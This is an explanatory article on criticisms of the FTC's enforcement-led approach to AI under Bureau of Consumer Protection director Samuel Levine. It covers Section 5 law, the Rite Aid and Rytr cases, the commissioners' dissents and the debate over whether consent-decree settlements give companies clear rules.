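# Criticisms of Samuel Levine's enforcement-led approach to AI at the Federal Trade Commission

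## How did Samuel Levine's FTC police AI, and under what law?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law across most of the US economy. From 2021 to January 2025 Samuel Levine ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection under Chair Lina Khan. Congress had passed no general statute on AI, so the bureau applied to AI companies the same broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices that it applied to weight-loss advertisers and car dealers. Critics objected that companies could not know the rules in advance, that some cases stretched the law, and that early action would deter innovation.

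### Levine and the commissioners

Before he became acting director in June 2021, Levine was an enforcement lawyer. He had prosecuted for-profit colleges for the Illinois Attorney General, worked in the FTC's Midwest office and advised Commissioner Rohit Chopra. The commissioners then approved his permanent appointment 5-0, the FTC announced.

A bureau director oversees investigations, lawsuits and the drafting of rules, but he cannot bring a case on his own authority. Staff recommend cases, and the commissioners vote on complaints and settlements. Levine's speeches carried the usual disclaimer that the views were his own and not necessarily the Commission's. Most critics of the AI programme therefore criticise the Khan majority and seldom name him, though there are exceptions. Levine became New York City's commissioner of consumer and worker protection in January 2026, and the law firm DLA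 Piper's client note *Mayor Mamdani signals aggressive consumer protection enforcement* (2026) described both him and Khan as enforcers with a record of interpreting consumer law aggressively.

### The two tests in Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2025) sets out separate tests for "deceptive" and "unfair" in an overview of its powers.

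A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, which in practice means that it matters to the consumer's decision. Because a claim only has to be likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to show that a particular customer believed it.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. It does not have to involve a false statement. Unfairness is the more flexible standard and, unlike deception, it can cover how a company uses an AI system as well as what the company claims about it.

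Neither test mentions any technology, and Levine relied heavily on this point. He told Axios in June 2024 that "the law hasn't changed" and that the obligations of companies that use AI hadn't changed either.

A case begins with an investigation, usually confidential, in which the bureau can compel documents, testimony and written answers. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may then settle by signing a consent order, in which it admits no liability but gives up its right to judicial review and must obey the order's terms. The Commission takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint instead, it goes to trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency and can appeal first to the commissioners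 and then to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also sue directly in federal court, where a settlement takes the form of a stipulated order that the judge signs.

Settling is cheaper than litigating, but when a company settles, no court decides whether the FTC's reading of Section 5 was right, which matters for the whole dispute over Levine's record.

### What a violation costs

For decades the FTC's main way of getting money back for consumers was Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. Many appeals courts had read that power to include refunds and the surrender of profits. In April 2021, two months before Levine took over the bureau, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The justices held that an injunction applies to future conduct and does not cover money for past harm. A lower court had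 ordered the payday lender in the case to pay $1.27 billion, according to the summary in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes a slower route that remained open to the FTC. For a first violation of Section 5, the agency must win an order in its own administrative process and then bring a second suit in federal court. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is hard to do for a new use of a new technology.

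Civil penalties, which are fines rather than refunds, have their own conditions. The maximum has been $53,088 per violation since January 2025. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), still listed that figure in July 2026.

| Situation | What the FTC can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| First breach of Section 5, suit directly in federal court | Injunction, no money | The breach is under way or about to happen |
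| First breach of Section 5, administrative case | Order to stop, then refunds through a second suit | A reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Breach of an existing FTC order | Civil penalties | The order is final |
| Breach of a trade regulation rule | Civil penalties and refunds | Penalties require actual or fairly implied knowledge; refunds do not |
| Practice that the FTC condemned earlier in a litigated case against another firm | Civil penalties | Actual knowledge of that decision |

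A first-time offender under Section 5 normally pays no fine, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit tells advertisers in *What Can You Buy for $51,744*. A consent order makes the next offence more expensive, but only for the company that signed it. A settlement does not expose competitors to penalties, because the FTC can use one company's case to seek penalties from others only if it litigated that case to a decision.

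Trade regulation rules, the binding rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive, would solve much of this. They set out in advance what the law forbids every company to do, and they let the Commission seek both fines and refunds. They are also slow to make. Under Section 18 of the FTC Act, the Commission must have reason to believe that a practice is already "prevalent" before it starts the process, must define the practice specifically, and must offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. For example, Levine recalled that staff first raised the rule against hidden "junk fees" with him in early 2022, and the Commission finished it in December 2024, for two industries. The prevalence requirement is especially awkward for AI, because an agency that wants to act early will often be looking at a practice that is not yet common.

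### Why Levine did not want to wait

Levine (2023) explained his reasoning most fully in *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation*, a September 2023 speech to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. He used the history of online privacy to argue for early action. In 2000 the Commission voted 3-2 to ask Congress for a privacy statute. Less than eighteen months later it dropped the request, citing the industry's progress in regulating itself, and settled for checking that websites published privacy policies and followed them. It asked again about a decade later, but Congress had still not acted when Levine spoke.

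He called these choices "grave mistakes". As evidence from two decades later, he cited the routine tracking of intimate details of people's lives, an 18-fold rise between 2017 and 2021 in reported losses from fraud that began on social media, and surveys in which eight in ten adults felt they had little or no control over how companies used their data.

Levine argued that self-regulation can work where there are clear objectives, an independent body to apply them, and a legal framework backed by an outside enforcer. Advertising has all three, and competitors there have a reason to report one another's false claims. In AI, he saw no agreement even on the objectives, and he saw companies making similar changes to their privacy policies to collect more data, without challenging one another.

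The history supports a narrower conclusion than Levine drew from it. The choice in 2000 and 2001 was between a new statute and the industry's promises, and the FTC had Section 5 all along. It was already policing deception when it held websites to their own privacy policies. If the mistake was to stop asking Congress for a law, bringing more cases under the old one is at best a partial correction. Levine could answer that his bureau used the old law differently, to limit what companies did with data and algorithms, while his predecessors had mostly made companies keep their promises.

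Levine gave three principles for AI. The first was to keep markets open so that newcomers could compete with the firms that had come to dominate the previous generation of the internet. He cited the FTC's suit against a large semiconductor merger and its proposed ban on noncompete clauses. The second was to use the agency's existing tools, "especially enforcement", against harms already visible. He listed the FTC's warnings that companies could be liable for using AI to defraud people or for helping others to do so, that automated decisions must not produce unlawful bias, and that claims about AI need evidence. The third was to expand the agency's toolkit with new rules and more technologists, whose number the FTC had roughly tripled under Khan.

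A year later, Levine (2024) told the same audience in *A Record of Results for American Consumers* that the FTC would not create a "regulatory sandbox" for AI, where companies can try out products under relaxed rules. He denied that this was hostility to the technology. In his view, honest developers lose business to firms that make things up.

### Rite Aid and Automators AI

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, took Section 5 furthest into the use of AI. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that between 2012 and 2020 the company had run facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid built a database of tens of thousands of images, including many low-quality ones from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches. It matched some customers to people Rite Aid had added to the database because of incidents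 thousands of miles away, and false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Employees acting on the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out, or called the police.

These allegations fit the unfairness test fairly well. Being falsely accused in front of one's family is an injury, and shoppers could hardly avoid a system that the company did not disclose and discouraged employees from mentioning. It is less clear whether the harm outweighed the benefits, because the FTC's announcement includes no estimate of how much theft the system prevented. The FTC instead based its complaint on missing precautions, alleging that Rite Aid had not asked its vendors whether anyone had tested the technology for accuracy, had not tracked false matches, and had not properly trained the staff who used it.

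The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to tell customers in future when it enrolled them in a surveillance database. The FTC also charged Rite Aid with breaching a 2010 data security order, but the announced terms include no fine or refunds; the company was in bankruptcy at the time. Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid's 'Reckless' Use* reported that Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which the company said concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. No court tested either account. The commissioners voted 3-0, but because the commission has five seats, that vote is not evidence of support from both parties.

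Automators AI was a much more ordinary case. Its operators took $22 million from consumers for online stores that AI would supposedly make profitable, and offered to coach others in running such stores. According to the FTC, most clients lost significant amounts, and Amazon and Walmart routinely suspended or closed the stores. This was simple deception, since the operators made a material claim about earnings without support, and the AI was mostly incidental. The FTC sued in August 2023 and settled in February 2024, again by a 3-0 vote. The companies and two of the three owners accepted a lifetime ban from the business and a $21.8 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it.

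The FTC was able to get a money judgment in a first case, even after *AMG*, because the complaint invoked the Business Opportunity Rule as well as Section 5, as State AG Report's *FTC Action Halts Alleged AI-Powered Earnings Scheme* noted. When a company breaks a rule, the FTC can seek refunds. It could therefore recover money where an old rule happened to cover the conduct, but no such rule covered something like Rite Aid's cameras.

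### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. "There is no AI exemption from the laws on the books," Khan said in the release, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets 'Fever Pitch' of AI Scams*.

A breakdown by the law firm Mintz (2024) shows that three of the five companies closely resembled Automators AI. Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine all used AI as a lure to sell business opportunities. The FTC said consumers lost at least $25 million to Ascend and more than $15.9 million to FBA Machine, which it had already sued in June. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer", allegedly without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The fifth company, Rytr, sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson objected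 to the complaint against Rytr.

The sweep therefore consisted mostly of conventional anti-fraud work. Critics who say Levine's FTC invented new law for AI have to base that claim on a few cases, most likely Rytr and perhaps Rite Aid, rather than on the programme as a whole.

### The rules on impersonation and fake reviews

The programme included rules as well as cases, although critics came to call it "regulation by enforcement". In his 2023 speech, Levine committed the bureau to using further tools wherever case-by-case enforcement was not fixing a problem, and two trade regulation rules relevant to AI followed.

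One rule bans impersonating government agencies and businesses, a fraud that voice cloning makes easier. The FTC proposed it in September 2022, and it took effect in April 2024. The other bans fake reviews and testimonials, including those that AI generates. The FTC proposed it in June 2023 and had finalized it by September 2024. Both rules apply whatever technology the offender uses. Levine valued them partly for their remedies. He had said in 2023 that the impersonation rule would let the FTC seek civil penalties and money for victims, which *AMG* had made so difficult under Section 5 alone.

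Levine (2025), in *Farewell Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, counted both among the measures that had "earned bipartisan support". He gave no vote counts, and a departing official's description is weaker evidence than a recorded vote. Still, his description suggests that the dispute was less about whether the FTC should act against AI-assisted fraud than about how far Section 5 reaches without a rule. The FTC had also proposed to extend the impersonation rule to anyone who supplies scammers with the "means and instrumentalities" of their fraud. That extension was still a proposal in September 2024, when the FTC used the same theory against Rytr under Section 5 itself.

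## Why did Holyoak and Ferguson object to the Rytr case?

The commissioners split 3-2 over Rytr on September 25, 2024, the National Law Review reported. The three Democrats voted to issue a complaint and accept a settlement. The two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted no because they thought the FTC was blaming a toolmaker for fraud without showing that any customer had committed it. Ferguson's dissent dealt with the deception charge and Holyoak's mostly with the unfairness charge, and each joined the other's dissent.

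### The tool, the charges and the order

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots. The FTC's *Complaint* concerned one of them, "Testimonial & Review", which Rytr had offered since April 2021. A user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed in a few keywords, and got up to three drafts. Every account included all the use cases. Free accounts had a character limit, and unlimited output cost $29 a month. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

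The FTC's evidence included draft reviews containing claims that the users' inputs did not support. One user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", and got a review by a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another typed "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review that began "I am a roofer by trade" and described the writer as a customer of more than two years.

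The rest of the evidence was the number of reviews that subscribers generated. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews, 114 over 1,000, and 630 over 100. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 for particular packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 1,260 a day. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands for a business of the same name.

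The FTC brought two charges under Section 5. It alleged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and that offering the tool was itself an unfair practice. It did not accuse Rytr of lying to anyone. Both charges relied on the allegation that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final on December 16, 2024, barred Rytr for twenty years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or advertised for that purpose. Rytr paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It kept its other tools, as the advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising (2024) noted in a comment supporting the settlement. The FTC, by then under Ferguson, set the order aside after a year.

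### From wool labels to software

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, began by noting that the FTC had not identified a misleading statement by Rytr. To bring a case against the company, the FTC needed the theory that a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive.

Ferguson traced that theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted sold clothing that it falsely labelled as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody because its retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held that Winsted was still a wrongdoer because it had given retailers the means to defraud shoppers. The case concerned unfair competition, but courts and the FTC later also applied its reasoning to deceptive practices.

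According to Ferguson, they had traditionally done so in two kinds of case:

- A company supplies a product that is deceptive in itself, or has no purpose except to help someone break Section 5. Mislabelled art is an example of the former. The latter includes the punch boards and push cards that manufacturers made for shops to run illegal lotteries.
- A company supplies false marketing material that others repeat to consumers, as the organisers of a pyramid scheme do when they pass false claims down to recruits.

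He argued that Rytr's tool fit neither category, because Rytr had written no false marketing and the tool had an obvious lawful use. People who find writing hard could use it to produce a first draft and then correct it. If a product broke the law merely because someone could use it to deceive people, pencils, printers and word processors would break the law too.

The comparison to pencils is the weak part of this argument, because a pencil does not supply a claim to two years of experience with a roofing company. The FTC had also alleged that the tool had practically no use except misuse, which is a much narrower claim than that it could be misused. Ferguson wrote that if this were true he "might agree" with the decision to file, because courts had long upheld orders against products like punch boards. Much of the legal disagreement therefore depends on how much honest use the tool got.

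Ferguson went too far in saying that the FTC had alleged no facts to make its answer plausible. The usage figures are such facts, and he did not discuss them. Nobody moves house often enough to need a hundred reviews of moving companies, let alone 83,000. But the figures cover only heavy users. The complaint does not say how many people generated one or two reviews, so it is impossible to say whether honest customers were rare or common. A few thousand honest customers would still account for a small share of the drafts, because the top 24 subscribers alone generated at least 240,000.

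The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) defended the case in its public comment, arguing that the form took in few facts and the software made up the rest, so almost any draft would be false if the customer posted it unchanged. A customer who wanted an honest review would have to replace most of the details with real ones, which would remove most of the time saved. Rytr's archived website listed four steps for making a review, none of which was editing. This supports the FTC's allegation better than the complaint does, but it concerns only the drafts and does not show what customers did with them.

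Truth in Advertising added that Rytr marketed itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, and that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews. The point about marketing is fair, but the one about buying is less so because anyone could use the review tool on a free account.

### What did Rytr know?

Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to violate Section 5. He cited *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark, learned that the licensee was using it to mislead buyers about who had made the clocks, and did nothing.

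He drew the evidence most awkward for the majority from the FTC's own rulemaking. The first draft of the impersonation rule would have made it illegal to provide the means for impersonation, regardless of what the provider knew. Commenters warned that this would catch unwitting suppliers. The FTC removed the provision and in March 2024 proposed a new version, limited to suppliers who "knew or had reason to know" what their goods or services were for. Six months later it charged Rytr without alleging knowledge. An agency can write a rule more narrowly than the statute behind it, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other, but the majority could have explained the difference, and the complaint contains no explanation.

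Ferguson also drew on two Supreme Court decisions about copyright. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Court held that selling Betamax video recorders, which people could use to copy television broadcasts unlawfully, did not violate copyright law so long as the recorders were capable of substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held the makers of file-sharing software liable, even though the software also had lawful uses, because they had distributed it intending to promote infringement. Ferguson concluded from these cases that supplying a useful product is innocent unless the supplier knowingly takes part in the wrongdoing, a principle he thought common to every part of the law.

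*Sony* helps Rytr only if honest use of the review tool was substantial, which is again the disputed fact. The answer also depends on which product one examines, because Rytr's whole package plainly had substantial lawful uses, while the review tool's are in doubt. *Grokster* helps Rytr somewhat, because the FTC never alleged that the company wanted its customers to cheat. The agency's official analysis in the Federal Register (2024) described the service as "intended to generate unlimited content" for reviews, but intending to generate text does not mean intending to deceive, and the top subscription included unlimited output for all 43 use cases.

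Still, the FTC may have been able to build a case on Ferguson's own terms. The usage figures came from Rytr's records, and tens of thousands of reviews from one account gave the company reason to ask what the customer was doing. Consumer Reports argued that Rytr met either standard, actual knowledge or reason to know. It also accused Ferguson of leaving out the second. He had included it, but he confused the matter by concluding that the government must show that a defendant "knew". If reason to know is enough, the FTC could have pleaded it from facts it already had. Actual knowledge would have been harder to plead, because nothing in the complaint shows that anyone at Rytr had looked at those accounts.

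### Holyoak and the unfairness test

The unfairness charge did not require a false statement by Rytr, so it avoided some of Ferguson's objections, but it had to meet all three parts of the unfairness test. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) challenged two of them, substantial injury and the weighing of benefits. She did not dispute that readers would struggle to avoid a convincing fake, which was the remaining part.

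Holyoak wrote that unfairness "requires proof—not speculation—of harm", and her main objection on injury was that the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted even one draft. She also questioned the agency's assumption that customers copied the text and published it without checking it, since Rytr offered them up to three versions to compare.

The statute covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before a review is posted if it can show that harm is likely. Holyoak's point is stronger as an argument about evidence. The FTC had the text of at least some drafts and could have searched for them on review sites. One match would have largely answered her, but the complaint contains none. Still, it is hard to think of a reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches other than to publish some of them. Holyoak conceded in a footnote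 that the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

Holyoak considered the failure to weigh benefits more serious. A drafting tool saves its users time, and if it leads people to write honest reviews they would not otherwise have written, other shoppers gain too. Even an invented detail can help. Someone reviewing dog shampoo might read a made-up sentence about shedding, remember that her own dog now sheds more, and say so. The FTC dismissed such gains by alleging that there were "no legitimate benefits to the public" from a service generating unlimited false reviews. That reasoning is circular, because the FTC assumed the reviews were false before considering whether the tool had any value.

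The benefits Holyoak attributed to the tool are also conjecture. She faulted the FTC for not naming a customer who had used it dishonestly, but she didn't name one who had used it honestly. The FTC was making the accusation, though, so the lack of evidence would probably have hurt it more in a trial.

Consumer Reports offered a precedent, the Qchex case, that neither dissent addressed. Qchex let customers create checks on any bank account number without proving that they controlled the account. The FTC sued, and a court found the practice unfair because the company had not taken reasonable precautions against fraud. A company can therefore violate Section 5 by ignoring an obvious and preventable danger, even if its product has honest uses. The match with Rytr is imperfect because Qchex's customers had used the service to draw on other people's accounts, while the FTC had not traced any Rytr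 draft to a consumer. If the FTC had based its charge against Rytr on missing precautions, as it did against Rite Aid, it would have had less need to claim that the tool was worthless.

That approach would also have suggested a different order. Holyoak thought a complete ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law. The order's wording supports her view, since it barred Rytr from selling even a review tool that asked the customer for every fact and only tidied the prose. Consumer Reports, which supported the ban, thought Rytr should have limited the number of reviews per customer and watched for abuse. Three other consumer groups wanted the company to block prompts clearly written to produce reviews in bulk.

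The majority kept the ban as it was. In letters answering public comments, the FTC (2024) told the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade associations that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts, and that merely offering a review generator was not necessarily illegal. It pointed to the number of reviews generated and how little the user had to type. This position is more defensible than the complaint's flat statement about legitimate use, but it came in letters sent three months later, and the FTC did not specify how many reviews would be too many or how little input would be too little.

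Rytr settled, so no judge decided between these readings. Holyoak objected to using settlements for claims that a court was "highly unlikely to credit", since other companies read settlements and may change their behaviour out of fear. By her account, Rytr had already stopped offering the tool, and the order cost it no money, so it had little to gain from a trial.

### Innovation and free speech

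The FTC may issue a complaint only if doing so is in the public interest, and Ferguson gave two reasons why this one was not. One was that regulating AI was premature. He wrote that neither the technology's critics nor its promoters really understood it, and that this was a reason to hold back. He feared that making developers liable for whatever use "some clever fraudster" might find would discourage them. The order removed one of Rytr's 43 features, so it would discourage other companies only if they read the case broadly. Ferguson gave no example of a developer who had done so, but he could hardly have had one on the day the FTC announced the case.

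His other reason was the First Amendment, which limits how far the government can restrict the things people use to speak. He cited decisions striking down limits on campaign spending and a tax on paper and ink. He argued that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might use it to write a fake review.

Consumer Reports replied that nobody has a constitutional right to deceive consumers. That is true of the person who posts a fake review, but it does not settle how the law should treat the software. Its comparison with ChatGPT is a better answer. ChatGPT produced ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant when Consumer Reports asked for them, but the organisation did not conclude that ChatGPT was illegal. Preventing every misuse of a general-purpose system is harder, and the restrictions could block valuable uses, so the balance of harms and benefits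 is different. The same reasoning protects Word, but it depends on the FTC weighing those harms and benefits, which Holyoak said it had not done.

### Where the two commissioners drew the line

Neither dissenter opposed FTC action against AI companies in general. A legal analysis, *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, described the Rytr action as new because it tried to hold a company directly liable for its customers' potential misuse, not because of the technology. The other Operation AI Comply votes are consistent with that reading. GALA's *As FTC Begins Grappling With AI Issues, Sweep Signals Differing Approaches* reported 5-0 votes in the business-opportunity cases, and both dissenters also supported the case against DoNotPay.

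DoNotPay's website had promoted its "robot lawyer" with a quotation attributed to the Los Angeles Times. The quotation came from a high-school student's article on a blog the newspaper hosts for young people. Ferguson (2024) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, "I am happy to vote for this complaint." Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that removing deception from the market helps honest firms compete. Khan joined Holyoak's statement, and Levine had made much the same argument about honest developers.

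Ferguson had set out his general position six days before the Rytr vote, in response to an FTC staff report that called for comprehensive federal legislation on AI. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, replied that contract, tort, civil rights and credit laws already protected consumers from automated decisions, and that the staff had identified no gap in them. He argued that early regulation would entrench the largest technology companies and drive developers abroad. He accepted that a time for such a law might come, but said that until then the FTC should enforce existing law when conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not". Levine, who told reporters that the law hadn't changed, could have agreed with this, but he and Ferguson disagreed about how far existing law reached.

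Two days after the Rytr vote, Ferguson (2024) conceded in *Staying in Our Lane*, a speech to consumer protection officials, that fake reviews were squarely the FTC's business. But he opposed condemning a whole category of product. He had taken the same position on NGL Labs, an anonymous messaging service that sent teenagers fake messages and then sold them a membership that would supposedly reveal the senders. He voted for that case but warned against treating all anonymous messaging for teenagers as unfair.

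Ferguson did not always read the FTC's powers narrowly, as the Evolv case that November shows. Evolv sold security scanners to schools and advertised them as "AI-powered". According to the FTC, they did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and at higher settings the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC recorded a 5-0 vote to sue and settle, but the two Republicans disagreed about a term that let certain school customers cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, called this effectively a refund, which the Supreme Court had ruled out in *AMG*. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments under contracts it had won by deception. Evolv had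 made the false claims itself, and that seems to have mattered more to him than the novelty of the remedy.

The Snap case is harder to classify. On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FTC referred a complaint about the company's My AI chatbot to the Department of Justice. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) mentioned alleged "risks and harms to young users" but gave few details. Snap said its safety and privacy processes were rigorous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). Ferguson and Holyoak did not take part in the 3-0 vote. Ferguson objected partly to the timing. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he accused the Democrats of rushing cases through in their last days. In a separate statement, Ferguson (2025) also said the complaint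 misread Section 5 and was in "direct conflict" with the First Amendment.

Ferguson had raised the same two objections in Rytr, which suggests he distinguished both a chatbot's conversations and a writing tool's drafts from a company's claims about its product. The complaint was not public, so outsiders could not check whether he had described it fairly. He promised a detailed statement if the Department of Justice filed the complaint.

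## Does case-by-case enforcement leave companies without clear rules?

The Rytr settlement left the makers of similar tools unsure where the legal limit was. Critics see this as typical of case-by-case enforcement, in which companies have to infer their duties from settlements that bind only the firms that signed them. Courts seldom review the legal theory behind a settlement, and a small firm may settle even when the theory is weak, because fighting it would cost more than obeying the order.

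### Who makes the charge

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, has applied this argument to AI in the most detail. When the White House asked in September 2025 for examples of federal rules and practices that hold back AI, Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025) replied in *Comments of TechFreedom* that companies had settled every FTC consumer protection case involving AI without judicial review, which left the law "underdeveloped and untested". A business that wanted to understand the FTC's position fully would have to read more than two hundred items tagged "artificial intelligence" on the agency's website. The FTC also removed some of its informal guidance in 2025, when it deleted several Khan-era blog posts about AI without explaining why.

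Dunstan and colleagues found Section 5 clearer on deception than on unfairness. They thought the deception cases gave companies some usable examples. Besides Evolv and DoNotPay, they cited IntelliVision, which the FTC accused of falsely claiming that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. They found only one unfairness case directly on point, Rytr. It suggests that the FTC considers how much legitimate use a tool has, how fast it produces text and how authentic the text seems, but many ordinary AI writing tools produce convincing text quickly.

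Their complaint about Rite Aid is weaker. They objected that the FTC's press release called the technology AI while the order mentioned only facial recognition and biometric systems. The order's narrower terms are more useful to a retailer, which does not need to know whether its cameras count as AI.

TechFreedom wanted the FTC to hold workshops, publish a policy statement with concrete examples, and revive "closing letters", in which the agency explains why it dropped an investigation. It did not want the FTC to leave AI alone. One of the three authors, Jung (2024), had said in a talk the year before that the FTC Act's flexibility lets the agency protect consumers as technology changes. Levine could have said the same. Much of this dispute is therefore about how well the FTC explained itself.

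The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, gave the matter less prominence. Its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for the same White House inquiry, begins with conflicting state laws and then lists thirteen current federal constraints, from medical software rules to visas. None of them is an FTC case. In separate comments on deregulation, the Chamber's Ashley Gum made a milder request for a "transparent, consistent" regulatory process at the FTC and other agencies.

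The consumer law scholar Jeff Sovern, who defends "regulation by enforcement", attributes the phrase to "the industry and some others" and names the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under Richard Cordray as a frequent target. TechFreedom calls the FTC's approach to AI a "common law of consent decrees", a phrase it took from the privacy lawyer Christopher Wolf.

### The argument over privacy settlements

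Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the FTC's privacy settlements worked in much the same way as common law, the rules that judges build up by deciding one case after another. Their starting point, which now troubles TechFreedom, was that the FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints but only one case had produced a judicial opinion. Of the 154 complaints they reviewed, all but six came with a settlement.

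Solove and Hartzog acknowledged that a consent order is legally a contract between the FTC and one company. But the FTC publishes each order with its complaint and rarely strays far from earlier ones, so lawyers study the settlements to advise other clients. Wolf told them that he read every order as soon as it came out. Toby Levin, a former senior attorney at the agency, told them that the intended audience was "every similarly situated company". Solove and Hartzog argued that general standards had become specific enough over fifteen years to resemble rules, and that critics were therefore wrong to say the FTC acted at random.

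FTC leaders also liked the comparison to common law. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* quotes former chair Edith Ramirez, who called the common-law approach "well-suited to find the right balance" between flexibility and certainty.

Hurwitz (2015), in *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, accepted that an agency may choose between making rules and bringing cases, and that the FTC had some good reasons for choosing cases. But he objected that a body of settlements lacks the features that make common law legitimate. In a lawsuit, each side argues its position and a judge gives reasons for choosing between them, whereas in a settlement the FTC writes the complaint and the company agrees not to contest it. For data security, Hurwitz suggested a simpler test that a company could easily check itself against, under which the unfair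 practice would be having no security policy at all.

*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, adds that the FTC's process probably produces different law than courts would. One likely reason is that judges sometimes reject an agency's theory, while settlements include no such rejections. Settlements show what companies have been willing to sign but don't establish the limits of the FTC's power. The closing letters TechFreedom proposes would partly address this by at least showing where the FTC itself had chosen not to act.

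Solove and Hartzog conceded that the FTC does not have to follow its earlier settlements, that its investigations are often secret until it announces the result, and that a company may settle to avoid publicity even when it could have won. Their argument is better as an account of how lawyers predict the FTC's behaviour than as a defence of the FTC's reading of the law.

Predicting what the FTC will do is harder with AI because there are fewer settlements to compare. A privacy lawyer in 2014 had well over a hundred, but a lawyer advising the maker of an AI writing tool in 2024 had only the Rytr order. The FTC set that order aside about a year later, so anyone who had relied on it as a precedent would have been wrong.

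*When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* (Becker, 2020) proposed that companies file comments on complaints and consent orders to make the FTC clarify its standards. But the comments on the Rytr case did not lead the FTC to set a limit that a developer could build into a product.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Two data security cases that were pending when Solove and Hartzog wrote later gave appeals courts a rare chance to consider these complaints.

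Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC sued the company for unfair security practices. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security Section 5 required. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the Third Circuit let the case go ahead. The court held that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, but that the FTC did not have to specify security measures in advance. Wyndham had fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The unfairness test weighs harms against benefits, and after the second break-in Wyndham had good reason to suspect that its security would fail that test. The court left room for a stricter notice standard where an agency asks judges to defer to its own interpretation of a law.

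The Third Circuit also partly supported both sides of the common-law dispute. It agreed with Wyndham that consent orders do little to clarify what the statute requires, because companies admit no liability in them and the orders mostly set future duties. But it thought the FTC's published complaints could help companies see which practices were risky. Wyndham then settled, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

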